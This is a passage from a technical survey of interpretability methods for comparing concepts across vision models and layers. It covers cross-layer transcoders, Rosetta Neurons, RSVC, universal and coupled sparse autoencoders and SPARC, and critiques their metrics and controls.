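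A large contribution from layer 2 does not show that a layer-2 concept caused the final output. The original MLP block at the last layer receives only its own input. The CLT learns to predict that block's output directly from earlier codes, but in the original network, layer 2's influence may pass through several blocks in between. Deleting the layer-2 term from the CLT's reconstruction tests only the reconstruction, because the layer-2 activation stays the same. To test causation, a researcher would have to edit that activation and run the original network from there.

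### Reading concept circuits from weights

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) use a CLT's weights to look for links that hold across images. They trained CLTs for CLIP, DINO and a supervised ViT on 250 million ImageNet tokens, with a dictionary size of 6,144 and an L0 of 35. Larger dictionaries or more active latents captured more variance but gave less interpretable concepts.

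An early latent s affects a later latent t if it writes something to the residual stream that t reads. If D_s→l is the atom that s writes at layer l and w_t is the encoder column of t, the weight of the link is

w(s → t) = ⟨Σ_l D_s→l, w_t⟩

with the sum taken over the layers between them. This needs no images, but it can give a large weight to two concepts that almost never occur together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply it by the share of cases in which both are active. A weight of 2 between concepts that are active together 1 percent of the time becomes 0.02, while a weight of 0.5 between concepts that are active together 20 percent of the time becomes 0.1. The resulting circuit does not change from image to image, but it does depend on the dataset that supplied the frequencies.

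To test the links, the researchers built a circuit for each of 50 ImageNet classes. They replaced the codes of ten upstream concepts with their averages and measured the accuracy on that class. They chose the ten concepts in several ways:

| Backbone | No change | Random concepts | Highest co-activation | Highest weights | Highest weight × co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
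| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The combined measure found more important concepts than either of its parts, so the weights add information that co-activation lacks. For CLIP, removing random concepts raised accuracy by 0.06, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths mean little. The test measures only the effect on the predicted class, and a concept could affect that class through a path other than the one in the circuit. Checking an individual link from s to t would require removing s and measuring the change in t.

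For individual images, Chen and colleagues instead compute links from gradients, as the residual replacement model does. They used these circuits on a bird dataset in which waterbirds usually appear over water. A classifier trained on CLIP's outputs recognized only 48 percent of waterbirds photographed on land. They compared circuits from images with water and land backgrounds and removed the concepts that appeared for only one background. Accuracy rose to 71 percent for waterbirds on land and fell from 98 to 95 percent for landbirds on land. Removing the same number of randomly chosen, strongly active concepts instead lowered accuracy for waterbirds on land to 22 percent.

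Links computed from CLT weights leave out much of what attention does. The formula follows a concept within one token's residual stream, but attention can move the concept to another token, where it can affect a latent in a later layer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their CLTs mainly capture the MLP blocks and that the circuits do not fully represent causal relations.

The researchers added up the links between each pair of layers and found dense connections among CLIP's deep layers, strong connections between DINO's early and middle layers, and mostly links between neighboring layers in the supervised ViT. They attribute these patterns to the training objectives. But they chose the dictionary size and sparsity on CLIP and used the same settings for the other two models, so some of the differences may reflect how well each CLT fits its backbone rather than how the backbone was trained.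 Training several CLTs per model with different seeds and settings would show which patterns persist.

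## Comparing models by matching concepts extracted separately

Two separately trained networks don't share coordinates the way two layers of one network do, so the cosine between their atoms does not show whether they represent the same concept. Often the cosine is undefined because the atoms differ in length. An atom from a small vision transformer has 384 entries, while one from a large vision transformer has 1,024. Even when the widths match, the cosine is arbitrary. Suppose two models each have two coordinates. The first represents stripes along (1, 0) and grass along (0, 1), and the second swaps the two. The two atoms for stripes then have a cosine of 0, while stripes in one model and grass in the other have a cosine of 1.

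Both models can still process the same images, which gives each concept a list of codes, one per image. A researcher can then compute the Pearson correlation between a list from one model and a list from the other. The correlation is 1 if one list is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other, and 0 if there is no linear relation between them. CKA also compares responses to shared inputs, but it gives one number per pair of layers rather than one per concept.

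### Rosetta Neurons

In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to single neurons. They compared five recognition models, including a DINO vision transformer and an MAE, with three image generators. A generator produced 1,600 images, which the recognition models processed. They enlarged the activation maps to a common size and correlated every neuron in the generator with every neuron in each recognition model, over all images and positions. They kept a pair if each neuron was among the other's five best matches, and grouped pairs that shared a generator neuron into sets spanning several models. This typically yielded about 50 concepts per dataset, such as heads, shirts, outlines and shading.

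The generator also helps identify a concept, because one can search for new images that activate the matched neurons. In one case, these images showed that a concept represented the color red, not hats. But the matches are based on correlation. *Rosetta Neurons* includes a photograph of a dog with its mouth closed in which matched neurons in two models are active where the tongue would usually be, so both models may be responding to the surroundings in which tongues appear.

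*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up on much larger models. It uses 50,000 generated images to match neurons in OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the masked-autoencoder family Pixio with neurons in image generators, keeping only pairs that are each other's best match. The number of matches grew roughly as Nᵅ, where N is the number of neurons and α is between 0.5 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match shrinks as models grow.

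Two candidates can be each other's best match even if their correlation is low, as long as neither correlates better with another candidate. Dravid and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure on untrained networks and found few matches and no trend with size. The trend also disappeared when they corrupted the alignment between the two models' inputs. These controls show that the matching procedure alone does not produce the trend, but they do not rule out cases like the dog's tongue.

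### Predicting one model's concepts from the other

Rosetta Neurons are by definition what models share, so they do not reveal what only one model has learned. Kondapaneni and colleagues developed RSVC (Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts) to find both. It works on one class at a time:

1. For each model, the researcher takes 100 images that the model assigns to the class, cuts them into 16 crops each, and extracts ten concepts, much as in CRAFT.
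2. The researcher pools the two sets of crops and runs all of them through both models. With each dictionary fixed, a nonnegative least squares fit gives the codes for the pooled crops.
3. A linear regression predicts the first model's codes from the second model's activations.
4. The similarity score of a concept is the correlation between its predicted and true codes on images that the regression has not seen.
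5. The researcher repeats steps 3 and 4 in the other direction.

If A₂ holds the second model's activations and Z₁ the first model's codes, the regression finds a matrix W that minimizes

(1/n) ‖A₂W − Z₁‖² + λ‖W‖₁

where n is the number of crops and the last term is λ times the sum of the absolute entries of W. This L1 penalty makes the regression rely on few neurons and reduces overfitting. Kondapaneni and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and averaged the weights of five regressions trained on different parts of the data.

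Suppose a concept's true codes on four crops are (0, 0, 1, 1). If the regression predicts (0, 0, 1, 1), the correlation between the predictions and the true codes is 1. If it predicts (0, 1, 0, 1), the correlation is 0, even though two of the four values are right, because the true code is 0 half the time and 1 half the time whichever value is predicted. Predictions of (0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3) also give a correlation of 1, since correlation doesn't depend on scale.

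Correlating the two sets of codes directly would be simpler, but the extraction may split the same information into different concepts for each model. Suppose four crops show a dog's ears and snout, only the ears, only the snout, and neither. One model has a single concept for both parts, with codes (2, 1, 1, 0), while the other has separate concepts for the ears and snout, with codes (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0). The combined concept has a correlation of only 0.71 with either separate concept, but it equals their sum. A regression on the second model's activations can find this sum. Kondapaneni and colleagues confirmed that direct matching usually gives lower scores and used it only for quick comparisons of many layers.

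RSVC also predicts each model's codes from its own activations. Even this prediction is imperfect, because the nonnegative fit is not a linear function of the activations and the penalty limits W. If a concept scores 0.50 across models, a same-model score of 0.55 means the low score is mostly due to the regression, while a same-model score of 0.95 means the other model probably lacks some information about the concept. Same-model scores were much higher than cross-model scores overall, but some important concepts in vision transformers were hard to predict even from the same model's activations.

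### A planted difference

To test whether RSVC finds a known difference, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on bird photographs, some with an added pink square of 20 by 20 pixels. For the first network, the square appeared on 70 percent of the images of one duck species, the common eider, so it helped to identify the species. For the second, it appeared on half the images of every class, so it didn't help to identify any of them. One of the first network's concepts responded to the square, and the second network's activations failed to predict this concept (the correlation was about 0). The same activations predicted two other eider concepts well, one for the bird's black and white pattern and one for water. The method can therefore detect a missing concept without marking every concept as different, at least when the difference is this clear.

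### Looking at the errors

The images with the highest true codes are a poor guide to how two models differ. Squared error penalizes mistakes on large codes most, so the regression may predict these codes accurately and the rest poorly. RSVC therefore also displays one group of images whose codes the regression greatly overestimates and another whose codes it greatly underestimates.

For the class "barbell", one ResNet-50 concept responds to hands and arms lifting a barbell. Predictions of this concept from a small vision transformer's activations were too high on weight plates and other gym equipment, and too low on images with people. This suggests that the transformer represents the equipment but has no separate feature for hands lifting it. In another case, DINO had a concept for the tail of a blue jay that could not be reproduced from MAE's activations.

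Kondapaneni and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to describe how a concept's top images differed from the images whose predictions were too high. Its descriptions resembled theirs. However, it labeled the two groups as different in meaning in all six published cases, all involving concepts with low similarity. Showing it two groups from a well-matched concept would test whether it ever reports no difference.

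### The replacement test

A concept that the second model predicts poorly may not affect the first model's output. In the replacement test, the researcher replaces one concept's column in the first model's codes Z₁ with the second model's predictions, multiplies the result by D₁ to get activations, and runs the first model's classifier on them. For comparison, the researcher repeats the test with predictions made from the first model's own activations.

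Suppose a classifier computes the barbell score as two times the code for hands plus the code for plates, and both codes are 1, so the score is 3. If the model's own activations predict 0.9 for hands, the score becomes 2.8. If the other model's activations predict 0.2, it becomes 1.4. The difference between these two scores, also 1.4, measures how much the other model's worse prediction matters to the classifier. If the weight on hands were 0.01 instead of 2, the difference would be only 0.007.

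Kondapaneni and colleagues measured the changes in the activations, class probabilities and predicted class. They also estimated each concept's importance by multiplying its code by the average gradient of the class score along the path from zero codes to the actual ones. The activations changed more when the prediction was worse. The class probabilities followed this pattern only for important concepts and hardly changed for unimportant ones. The test runs only the first model's classifier, so it shows that the difference matters for that model, but the second model may use other features and classify the images just as well.

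### Four pairs of models

RSVC compared four pairs at the penultimate layer:

| Pair | Accuracy, percent | Width of activations | Similarity | Important but dissimilar concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | 70.6 and 79.8 (ImageNet) | 512 and 2,048 | mostly above 0.6 | several |
| ResNet-50 and small ViT | 79.8 and 81.3 (ImageNet) | 2,048 and 384 | mostly above 0.6 | several |
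| Small and large ViT | 81.3 and 85.8 (ImageNet) | 384 and 1,024 | mostly above 0.6 | several |
| DINO and MAE, base size | 71.2 and 71.2 (NABirds) | 768 and 768 | 0.80 on average | none reported |

Most concepts are therefore at least partly predictable from another model, but some of the exceptions affect classification. One of the least similar concepts was a concept from the small ViT for mixed fruit in the class "strawberry", which ResNet-50 could not reproduce at all.

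Comparing DINO and MAE with a second fine-tuning seed gave the same average, 0.80, so the average is stable. It doesn't show that DINO and MAE are more alike than the other pairs, because these two were fine-tuned on birds, while the models in the other pairs classify ImageNet. In the replacement test, small drops in correlation between DINO and MAE also changed the model's behavior about as much as larger drops did in the other pairs.

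In a rough comparison of the other layers by direct matching, similarity was highest in early layers, fell with depth, and rose slightly near the end. In the two supervised transformers, layers 4 to 9 of the small model resembled layers 5 to 20 of the large one. DINO's first three layers resembled MAE's first eight, but its later layers resembled MAE's much less. This may be due to the difference between DINO's and MAE's losses. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that it may reflect the difference between supervised and self-supervised training, but that seems less likely because both models were pretrained without labels and fine-tuned on the same ones.

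Some of the dissimilar concepts matched differences in the models' training. A ResNet-18 trained on cars and birds had one concept for a racing stripe found on a particular Mustang and another for features of Mercedes cars. A network trained only on birds could not reproduce either, and its own car concepts were mostly based on color. But the bird network also had concepts that the first network could not reproduce, such as a vague one for sandy textures. The researchers also chose their examples partly for being easy to interpret.

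### CLIP and DINOv2 side by side

Stevens and colleagues compared CLIP and DINOv2 by inspection. They trained an SAE on each model, picked an interesting CLIP latent, and looked for the DINOv2 latent that responded most similarly to the same pictures. They then checked which ImageNet photographs activated the DINOv2 latent most.

One CLIP latent responds to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the wavy pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 latent also responds to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activate it most show lamps. Another CLIP latent responds to accidents, including car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. In DINOv2, the researchers found latents for parts of such scenes, such as crumpled metal in photographs, but none that covered all the styles.

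Stevens and colleagues conclude that captions teach CLIP cultural and abstract concepts that purely visual training does not. They suggest this could explain why some vision-language models perform better with both CLIP and DINOv2 as image encoders. The examples make this plausible, but they are few and have no matching score. All the published searches also start from a CLIP latent, so they cannot show how many DINOv2 concepts CLIP lacks.

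Failing to find one matching latent is also weaker evidence that DINOv2 lacks the concept than failing to predict the concept from its activations. DINOv2's SAE may have split "accident" over several latents, as in the example of ears and snouts. Predicting the CLIP latent's codes from DINOv2's activations, as RSVC does, would test this. Even if the prediction failed, the cause could be the two models' different training images.

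### CLIP before and after adaptation

Matching is easier when one model is a modified version of the other. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* uses an SAE called PatchSAE to compare CLIP with a version adapted by MaPLe. MaPLe adds learned tokens to CLIP's image and text networks, trains them on a few labeled images per class, and leaves the original weights unchanged. The same SAE can therefore process the activations of both versions, and each latent is the same direction in both.

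For each class in 11 datasets, the researchers identified the latents that were most active before and after adaptation. These are the average numbers per class for four of the datasets, with the accuracy on the classes that MaPLe trained on:

| Dataset | Highly active in both | Only before | Only after | CLIP accuracy, percent | MaPLe accuracy, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.9 | 73.8 |
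| Flowers102 (flower species) | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3 | 88.1 |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1 | 75.2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6 | 73.1 |

On Flowers102, accuracy rose by 32 points while the most active latents hardly changed. When Lim and colleagues kept only a class's most active latents and set the others to zero, MaPLe classified more accurately than CLIP with the same number of latents. They conclude that most of the improvement comes from new links between existing concepts and classes. EuroSAT is the main exception, since more than a third of its highly active latents after adaptation were new.

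MaPLe also changes the text vectors that CLIP compares with the image, so the new links may lie largely outside the image network. Combining the adapted text network with the original image network would show how much of the improvement remains without changing the image activations.

Using an SAE trained on the original CLIP also makes new concepts harder to find. If adaptation created a direction missing from the dictionary, it would mostly appear as reconstruction error. The researchers trained another SAE on a version of CLIP that MaPLe had adapted to ImageNet, and the experiments with selected latents gave consistent results. This shows that both dictionaries contain information useful for classification, but a direct test for new concepts would compare the reconstruction error before and after adaptation. Full fine-tuning, which changes the weights, might alter the concepts more than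 MaPLe does.

### What can lower or raise a score

A low score may come from the extraction rather than a difference between the models. Because SAE dictionaries vary between training runs, a CLIP latent without a partner in one DINOv2 dictionary might have one in another. Searching for the Brazil concept in a second SAE trained on CLIP would show how often a concept disappears even when the model stays the same. For RSVC, the equivalent check is to repeat the factorization with new starting points and examine only concepts whose codes recur. The number of concepts extracted also matters, since the number of dissimilar ones rose disproportionately when Kondapaneni and colleagues extracted 20 per class instead of 10.

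A low score can also come from the regression itself. Raising λ lowers scores because it sets more weights to zero. The same-model baseline identifies concepts that the regression cannot predict even under the best conditions, but it misses concepts that one model stores along a direction and the other stores in a nonlinear form. A small nonlinear network trained on the same activations would detect such a concept in both models. If it succeeds where the linear regression fails, both models have the information but store it differently.

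If a score stays low after these checks, the models probably do differ, but not necessarily because of the factor under study. Comparing two models trained the same way with different seeds shows how much difference to expect by chance. The score of 0.80 between DINO and MAE is therefore better compared with the 0.89 between two DINO seeds than with a perfect score of 1.

High scores can be misleading because the parts of a photograph occur together. Suppose a model has a concept for a bird's tail, and another model can only tell birds from background. If half of the crops show background and half show parts of the bird, with the tail in half of those, the two lists of codes might be

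tail: (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1)

bird: (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1)

Their correlation is 0.58, although the second model has no information about tails. A similarity of 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that two models share a specific concept. The correlation would drop to zero if it were computed on the bird crops alone.

Shuffling one model's images gives the score expected by chance, but it also destroys the co-occurrence that causes this problem. A more demanding baseline predicts the codes from an untrained network or from simple measurements such as average color and brightness. Separating two concepts that nearly always occur together requires images that contain only one of them, such as photographs of hands without a barbell or photographs edited to remove one of the two. If the prediction still follows the true codes on these images, co-occurrence cannot explain the match.

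## Comparing models through a shared dictionary

When researchers extract concepts from two models separately, a concept from one may have no match in the other only because the two dictionaries divide the same information differently. Joint training avoids this by giving all the models one set of latents. A crosscoder computes its code from all the models' activations together. A universal SAE computes the code from one model at a time, so researchers can check whether each model activates a latent on its own.

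### How a universal SAE trains

Thasarathan and colleagues developed the universal SAE and applied it to DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised ViT. Each model i has its own encoder E_i and its own dictionary D_i, but latent k should stand for the same concept in all of them. Each training step picks one model at random, encodes a batch of its activations under a TopK rule, and reconstructs every model's activations from the resulting codes:

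Z = E_i(A_i)

L = Σ_j ‖A_j − Z D_j‖

Here i is the chosen model and j runs over all the models. In practice, the researchers replaced this norm with the sum of absolute errors, which improved training and made the concepts easier to interpret.

The step then updates only E_i and D_i, so the encoder has to learn codes that the other, fixed dictionaries can decode. Suppose SigLIP's dictionary has an atom for stripes at latent 5 and one for grass at latent 9. If DINOv2's encoder used latent 9 for stripes, SigLIP's dictionary would reconstruct a striped patch as grass, and the loss would be higher than if the encoder used latent 5.

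The loss compares activations row by row, so each row has to correspond to the same part of the image in every model. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore drop the [CLS] tokens and interpolate DINOv2's 16 × 16 grid of patch tokens to the 14 × 14 grid of the other two models. With linear interpolation along a row of the grid, the second new token would be 79 percent DINOv2's second token and 21 percent its third. Interpolation aligns the positions but slightly blurs DINOv2's activations.

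The dictionary has 6,144 latents, eight times the width of the last-layer activations. The researchers standardize each model's activations so that the model with the largest values does not dominate the loss.

### Reconstruction across models

For every pair of models, a code from one model reconstructed the other's activations better than the mean activation did. In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) retrained a universal SAE on the same three model families and report an average cross-model R² of 0.20. On average, then, one model's code explains about a fifth of the variance in another's activations. Some of that explained variance may come from coarse properties, such as whether a patch shows sky or an animal.

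Joint training also makes each model's own reconstruction somewhat worse. In the original experiment, R² was 0.77 for DINOv2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for the supervised ViT, compared with about 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 for separate SAEs. On photographs of celebrities, R² was 0.75 for DINOv2 but only 0.45 for the supervised ViT. In these photographs, one concept for the lower jaws of animals was also active on human jaws.

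### Firing entropy and co-fire proportion

A latent "fires" on a patch when its code exceeds a small threshold. Let F_ik be the number of patches on which latent k fires in model i, and let M be the number of models. The firing entropy of latent k is

FE_k = −(1/log M) Σ_i p_i log p_i, with p_i = F_ik / Σ_j F_jk

If a latent fires on 500 patches in each of three models, every p_i is 1/3 and the entropy is 1. If it fires on 500 patches in two models and on none in the third, the entropy is log 2 / log 3 ≈ 0.63. A latent that fires in only one model has an entropy of 0.

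Thasarathan and colleagues found more than 1,000 latents at the maximum entropy, a second peak near 0.6, and few latents below 0.2. They interpret the second peak as concepts that two of the models share. This is plausible, but counts of 770, 115 and 115 across the three models also give an entropy of 0.64, so the individual counts are needed to confirm it.

Equal counts do not mean that a latent fires on the same patches. Suppose it fires on 100 patches in each model, but these show dogs in DINOv2, cars in SigLIP and grass in the supervised ViT. The entropy is 1 even though the models share no concept. The co-fire proportion detects this problem:

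CFP_ik = C_k / F_ik

where C_k is the number of patches on which latent k fires in all the models. In the example it is 0. If 60 of the 100 patches were the same in every model, it would be 0.6.

The reported proportions were 0.266 for DINOv2, 0.344 for SigLIP and 0.326 for the supervised ViT. These are far above chance for a sparse concept. If a latent fired independently on 1 percent of patches in each model, its expected co-fire proportion would be 0.01², or 0.0001. Among the 1,000 latents that contribute most to reconstruction, about 100 had proportions between 0.5 and 0.8.

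Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that SigLIP and the supervised ViT share more concepts with each other than with DINOv2. The co-fire proportion cannot show this, because a co-fire requires the latent to fire in all three models. For a given latent, the co-fire count C_k is the same for every model, so a lower proportion only means that the latent fires on more patches in that model. Counting co-fires for each pair of models would test the suggestion.

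### Shared concepts and importance

Thasarathan and colleagues measured a latent's importance by its energy, the squared length of its atom multiplied by its average code. The correlation between energy and the number of co-fires was 0.63 across all latents and 0.89 among those with at least 1,000 co-fires. They conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal.

However, a latent that fires often tends to have more co-fires and more energy. Suppose two latents have the same co-fire proportion and the same strength when active, but one fires on ten times as many patches. The more frequent latent has ten times as many co-fires and 100 times the energy, although the two are equally universal. Correlating energy with the co-fire proportion would reduce this problem. Energy also measures a concept's contribution to the reconstruction, which can differ from its effect on the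 model's output.

### Overlap with separately trained SAEs

Thasarathan and colleagues also trained an ordinary SAE on each model and paired its atoms with those of the universal SAE. Cosine similarity exceeded 0.5 in 38 percent of pairs for the supervised ViT, 26 percent for DINOv2 and 23 percent for SigLIP. Random vectors with the same mean and variance as the separate dictionaries produced no pairs above 0.5.

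The researchers infer that universal training finds concepts that may not emerge in separate training. But two ordinary SAEs trained on the same activations can also disagree considerably, so some unmatched concepts may reflect differences between runs. Comparing two ordinary SAEs of the same size would show how many do. The average cosine was higher for the 1,000 latents with the most co-fires, at 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for the supervised ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP. Many of the widely shared concepts therefore resemble ones that separate training finds.

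### Concepts specific to one model

Latents with low firing entropy suggest which concepts only one model represents. Those that fired only for DINOv2 included latents for lines converging on a vanishing point, scenes tilted to the left or right, objects at different depths, and the top faces of boxes. SigLIP's included one for stars, which responded to both the shape and the printed word, and another for musical instruments and written notes.

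These patterns fit DINOv2's training on several crops of each image and SigLIP's training on captions. But as with separate SAEs, a latent that fires only for DINOv2 does not prove that SigLIP lacks the concept. Trying to predict the latent's activations from SigLIP's activations, as in RSVC, would be a better test.

### Coordinated activation maximization

A shared latent also lets researchers generate an image for each model that shows what activates the concept most. For latent k and model i, coordinated activation maximization searches for

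x_i* = argmax_x [ z_k(x; i) − λR(x) ]

where z_k(x; i) is the latent's code for image x in model i, and R penalizes unnatural images. The search treats the image as a sum of light and dark waves, and it changes their positions while keeping their strengths fixed.

For many concepts, including curves, crosses and keypads, Thasarathan and colleagues found recognizable versions of the same pattern in all three models. DINOv2's versions of simple patterns were larger. For a concept that highlights brown grass in photographs, some of the generated images also contained birds, so the latent may respond to animals as well as grass in those models. This difference might not show up in the top photographs alone. The results still need to be checked on ordinary photographs, because the search can find images unlike anything the model encounters in use.

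### SPARC

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) criticizes the universal SAE because nothing forces the models to activate the same latents for the same image. It also argues that choosing one encoder at random can make training unstable and uneven.

SPARC selects the same latents for all the models by adding their pre-activations and applying TopK to the sum, a rule called Global TopK. Suppose K is 1 and two models have pre-activations (2, 1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5, 1.8). Applying TopK separately would select the first latent for one model and the third for the other. The sum is (2, 3, 1.8), so Global TopK selects the second latent for both. Each model keeps its own value for that latent, here 1.5 for both models, because reconstructing different models' activations may require different values.

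SPARC encodes every model at each step and uses the loss

L = Σ_i e(a_i, z_i D_i) + λ Σ_{i≠j} e(a_j, z_i D_j)

where e is a normalized squared error. The first sum covers each model's own reconstruction, and the second covers reconstruction from the other models' codes.

The main experiment used large versions of DINOv2 and CLIP, and treated CLIP's text network, which encodes the captions, as a third model. Each network produced one vector per image or caption, so the codes do not form a map over patches. The images came from Open Images, a collection of photographs with object labels.

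To test whether a latent has the same meaning in two models, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues take the 50 images that activate it most in each model and count their labels. If a_c and b_c are the two counts for label c, the similarity is

J = Σ_c min(a_c, b_c) / Σ_c max(a_c, b_c)

For example, counts of 40 dogs and 10 patches of grass in one model, and 30 dogs and 20 cats in the other, give 30/70 = 0.43. The average over all latents and pairs of models was much higher with Global TopK:

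| Method | Selection of latents | Cross-reconstruction in the loss | Label similarity | Latents active in all three models, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | joint | yes | 0.80 | 84.4 |
| SPARC variant | joint | no | 0.73 | 98.2 |
| SPARC variant | separate | yes | 0.26 | 43.6 |
| SPARC variant | separate | no | 0.17 | 85.7 |
| Universal SAE | separate | yes | 0.22 | 45.3 |

Joint selection alone achieves 0.73, partly because of how the rule works. A latent can be active only on images for which the joint rule selects it, so every model's top 50 images come from the same pool. If the rule selects a latent for 60 images and the latent is active on all of them in two models, the two top-50 lists must share at least 40 images.

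The universal SAE was also a weak baseline in this experiment. It explained only 11 percent of the variance of DINOv2's own activations, compared with 77 percent in the original study. The two experiments used different activations and settings, but a dictionary that reconstructs activations this poorly is unlikely to be a fair test of the method. In Zhu and Luo's comparison, SPARC had a higher cross-model R² than the universal SAE (0.41 versus 0.20) but a lower R² for each model's own activations (0.55 versus 0.61).

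SPARC did not reconstruct every model's activations well. When DINOv2, Swin (a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows) and a supervised ViT shared a dictionary, the R² for Swin's own activations was −1.57, meaning the reconstruction was much worse than predicting the mean. When five image models shared a dictionary, the R² for Swin was 0.58.

### Concepts shared with text

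SPARC includes a text network, so a researcher can use words to search a model that was never trained on text. For example, one latent responds both to cats in photographs and to the word "cat" in captions. To locate an object with DINOv2, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues take the inner product of DINOv2's code for the image and the text network's code for the object's name. They then use the gradients of this product to find the image regions that contribute most to it.

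On COCO photographs, the average overlap between these regions and the true outlines was 0.143. CLIP's own image and text vectors scored 0.157, so the shared dictionary let DINOv2 do almost as well on this rather weak measure. The method was less specific for common objects. More than 500 latents received the label "person" and nearly 300 the label "car", and some of these latents highlighted regions in images that contained neither.

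### Whether each encoder works alone

SPARC's Global TopK makes each model's code depend on the other models. For example, DINOv2's code for a photograph can change when the caption changes, even though its activations stay the same. High similarity between joint codes therefore does not show that the encoders would activate the same latents if each were used separately.

*SharedSAE* (2026), a study of a shared dictionary for language models, tests this by measuring alignment both when all the models select latents together and when one model selects them alone. Reconstruction was better when one model selected alone for three of the four sets of activations. SPARC would need the same test on vision models.

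In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) trained a crosscoder on DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised ViT and scored how well its concepts transferred between models. The score was 0.794 with the joint code but 0 with each encoder's separate code, which shows that a joint code can work well even when the individual encoders work poorly alone. SPARC has a cross-reconstruction loss that might prevent such a collapse.

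### Reconstruction without matching concepts

Dhimoila and colleagues distinguish translation, in which one model's code reconstructs another model's activation, from concept consistency, in which both models have the same code. Translation does not guarantee concept consistency, because an overcomplete dictionary can reconstruct the same vector in several ways. If the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both reconstruct (1, 1) but share no active latent.

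In their tests, the universal SAE scored 0.731 for translation but only 0.435 for concept consistency. They therefore added a term to the loss that penalizes differences between codes:

L_code = ‖z_i − z_j‖²

where z_i and z_j are two models' codes for the same input. Their Coupled SAE combines this with a translation loss. It scored 0.732 for translation and 0.795 for consistency, using matched inputs for only 1 percent of the training data. For the rest, it compared the overall distributions of activations and codes.

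Dhimoila and colleagues also tested their alignment score with human participants. Participants saw images that activated a latent in one model, then chose which of two other sets of images activated the matching latent in another model. For latents with high alignment scores, the odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times those for SAEs trained without alignment, and 1.5 times those for latents with low scores. This supports using the score to measure similarity in visual meaning, though latents with similar top images can still respond differently to other inputs.

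### A dictionary with private parts

A universal SAE has no separate place for concepts that only one model represents. Zhu and Luo add one. Their method maps every model's activations to 768 dimensions with a fixed random matrix and uses one encoder for all of them. A learned gate g_k, between 0 and 1, divides each latent between a shared dictionary D and a private dictionary P_i for model i:

â_i = (g ⊙ z_i)D + ((1 − g) ⊙ z_i)P_i

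where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction, accurate reconstruction from the shared part alone, and similar shared codes across models.

For DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised ViT, the full reconstruction had an average R² of 0.60, and the shared part alone had 0.54. DINOv2's private concepts again emphasized geometric structure and spatial patterns. This partly supports the earlier finding with a different method, although the concept names in both studies came from looking at selected images.

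The value of 0.54 measures how well a model's own shared code reconstructs that same model, so it does not show that the models share most of their concepts. A dictionary could reach this value by using a third of its atoms for each model, with no concept in common. The loss on code differences discourages this solution, but the retrieval results suggest that the alignment is loose. In a test with four models and 5,000 images, the reconstruction from one model retrieved the same image from another as its closest match about 3 percent of the time. Chance is 0.02 percent, so the codes contain shared information but seldom enough to identify the image.

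The division of concepts into shared and private parts also depends on the loss weights, not only on the models. Zhu and Luo acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose the weight on the gate.

### The built-in preference for shared concepts

A universal SAE's loss favors shared concepts. Suppose the TopK rule leaves room for one more latent on a DINOv2 token. A concept for fur would lower the reconstruction error by 1 in each of the three models, while a concept for perspective would lower it by 2 in DINOv2 and not at all in the others. The loss of an ordinary SAE trained on DINOv2 would favor perspective, but a universal SAE's loss would favor fur because it lowers the total error by 3 instead of 2.

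Thasarathan and colleagues use this bias toward shared latents to explain why the most widely shared concepts also appear in separate SAEs. Because of the bias, the number of shared latents is weak evidence about how much the models have in common, and the scarcity of latents specific to one model is equally weak evidence that such concepts are rare. A DINOv2-only latent that appears despite the bias probably captures a substantial part of DINOv2's activations.

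The positive cross-model R² shows that the two models share some information, so the preference does not explain everything. If they had no related information, a code from one could not predict the other's activations on new images better than their mean. R² does not show how many separate concepts the shared information contains.

Training SAEs separately avoids this preference. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) trained a TopK SAE on each model and tested whether different models place the same images close together. Sparse codes typically agreed more across models than the original activations did, especially when the models had different training objectives and types of input. However, agreement about which images are similar does not show that individual latents match.

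### Controls for universality

One control would train a universal SAE on mismatched images, for example by pairing DINOv2's tokens from one photograph with SigLIP's tokens from another. The training objective would stay the same, but the paired tokens would share no image-specific information, so cross-model R² on correctly paired test images should fall to about zero. Firing entropy might remain high because it depends only on how often latents fire, so this control would show how much of its peak at 1 is meaningful. Patterns tied to position could survive if the shuffled tokens kept their places in the grid, so the researchers would also need a version that shuffles positions.

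In a related test, Dhimoila and colleagues trained without matched inputs and compared only the overall distributions of activations or codes. Cross-model R² and concept consistency were both zero. An alignment loss, at least in that form, therefore does not produce matching concepts without correctly paired inputs.

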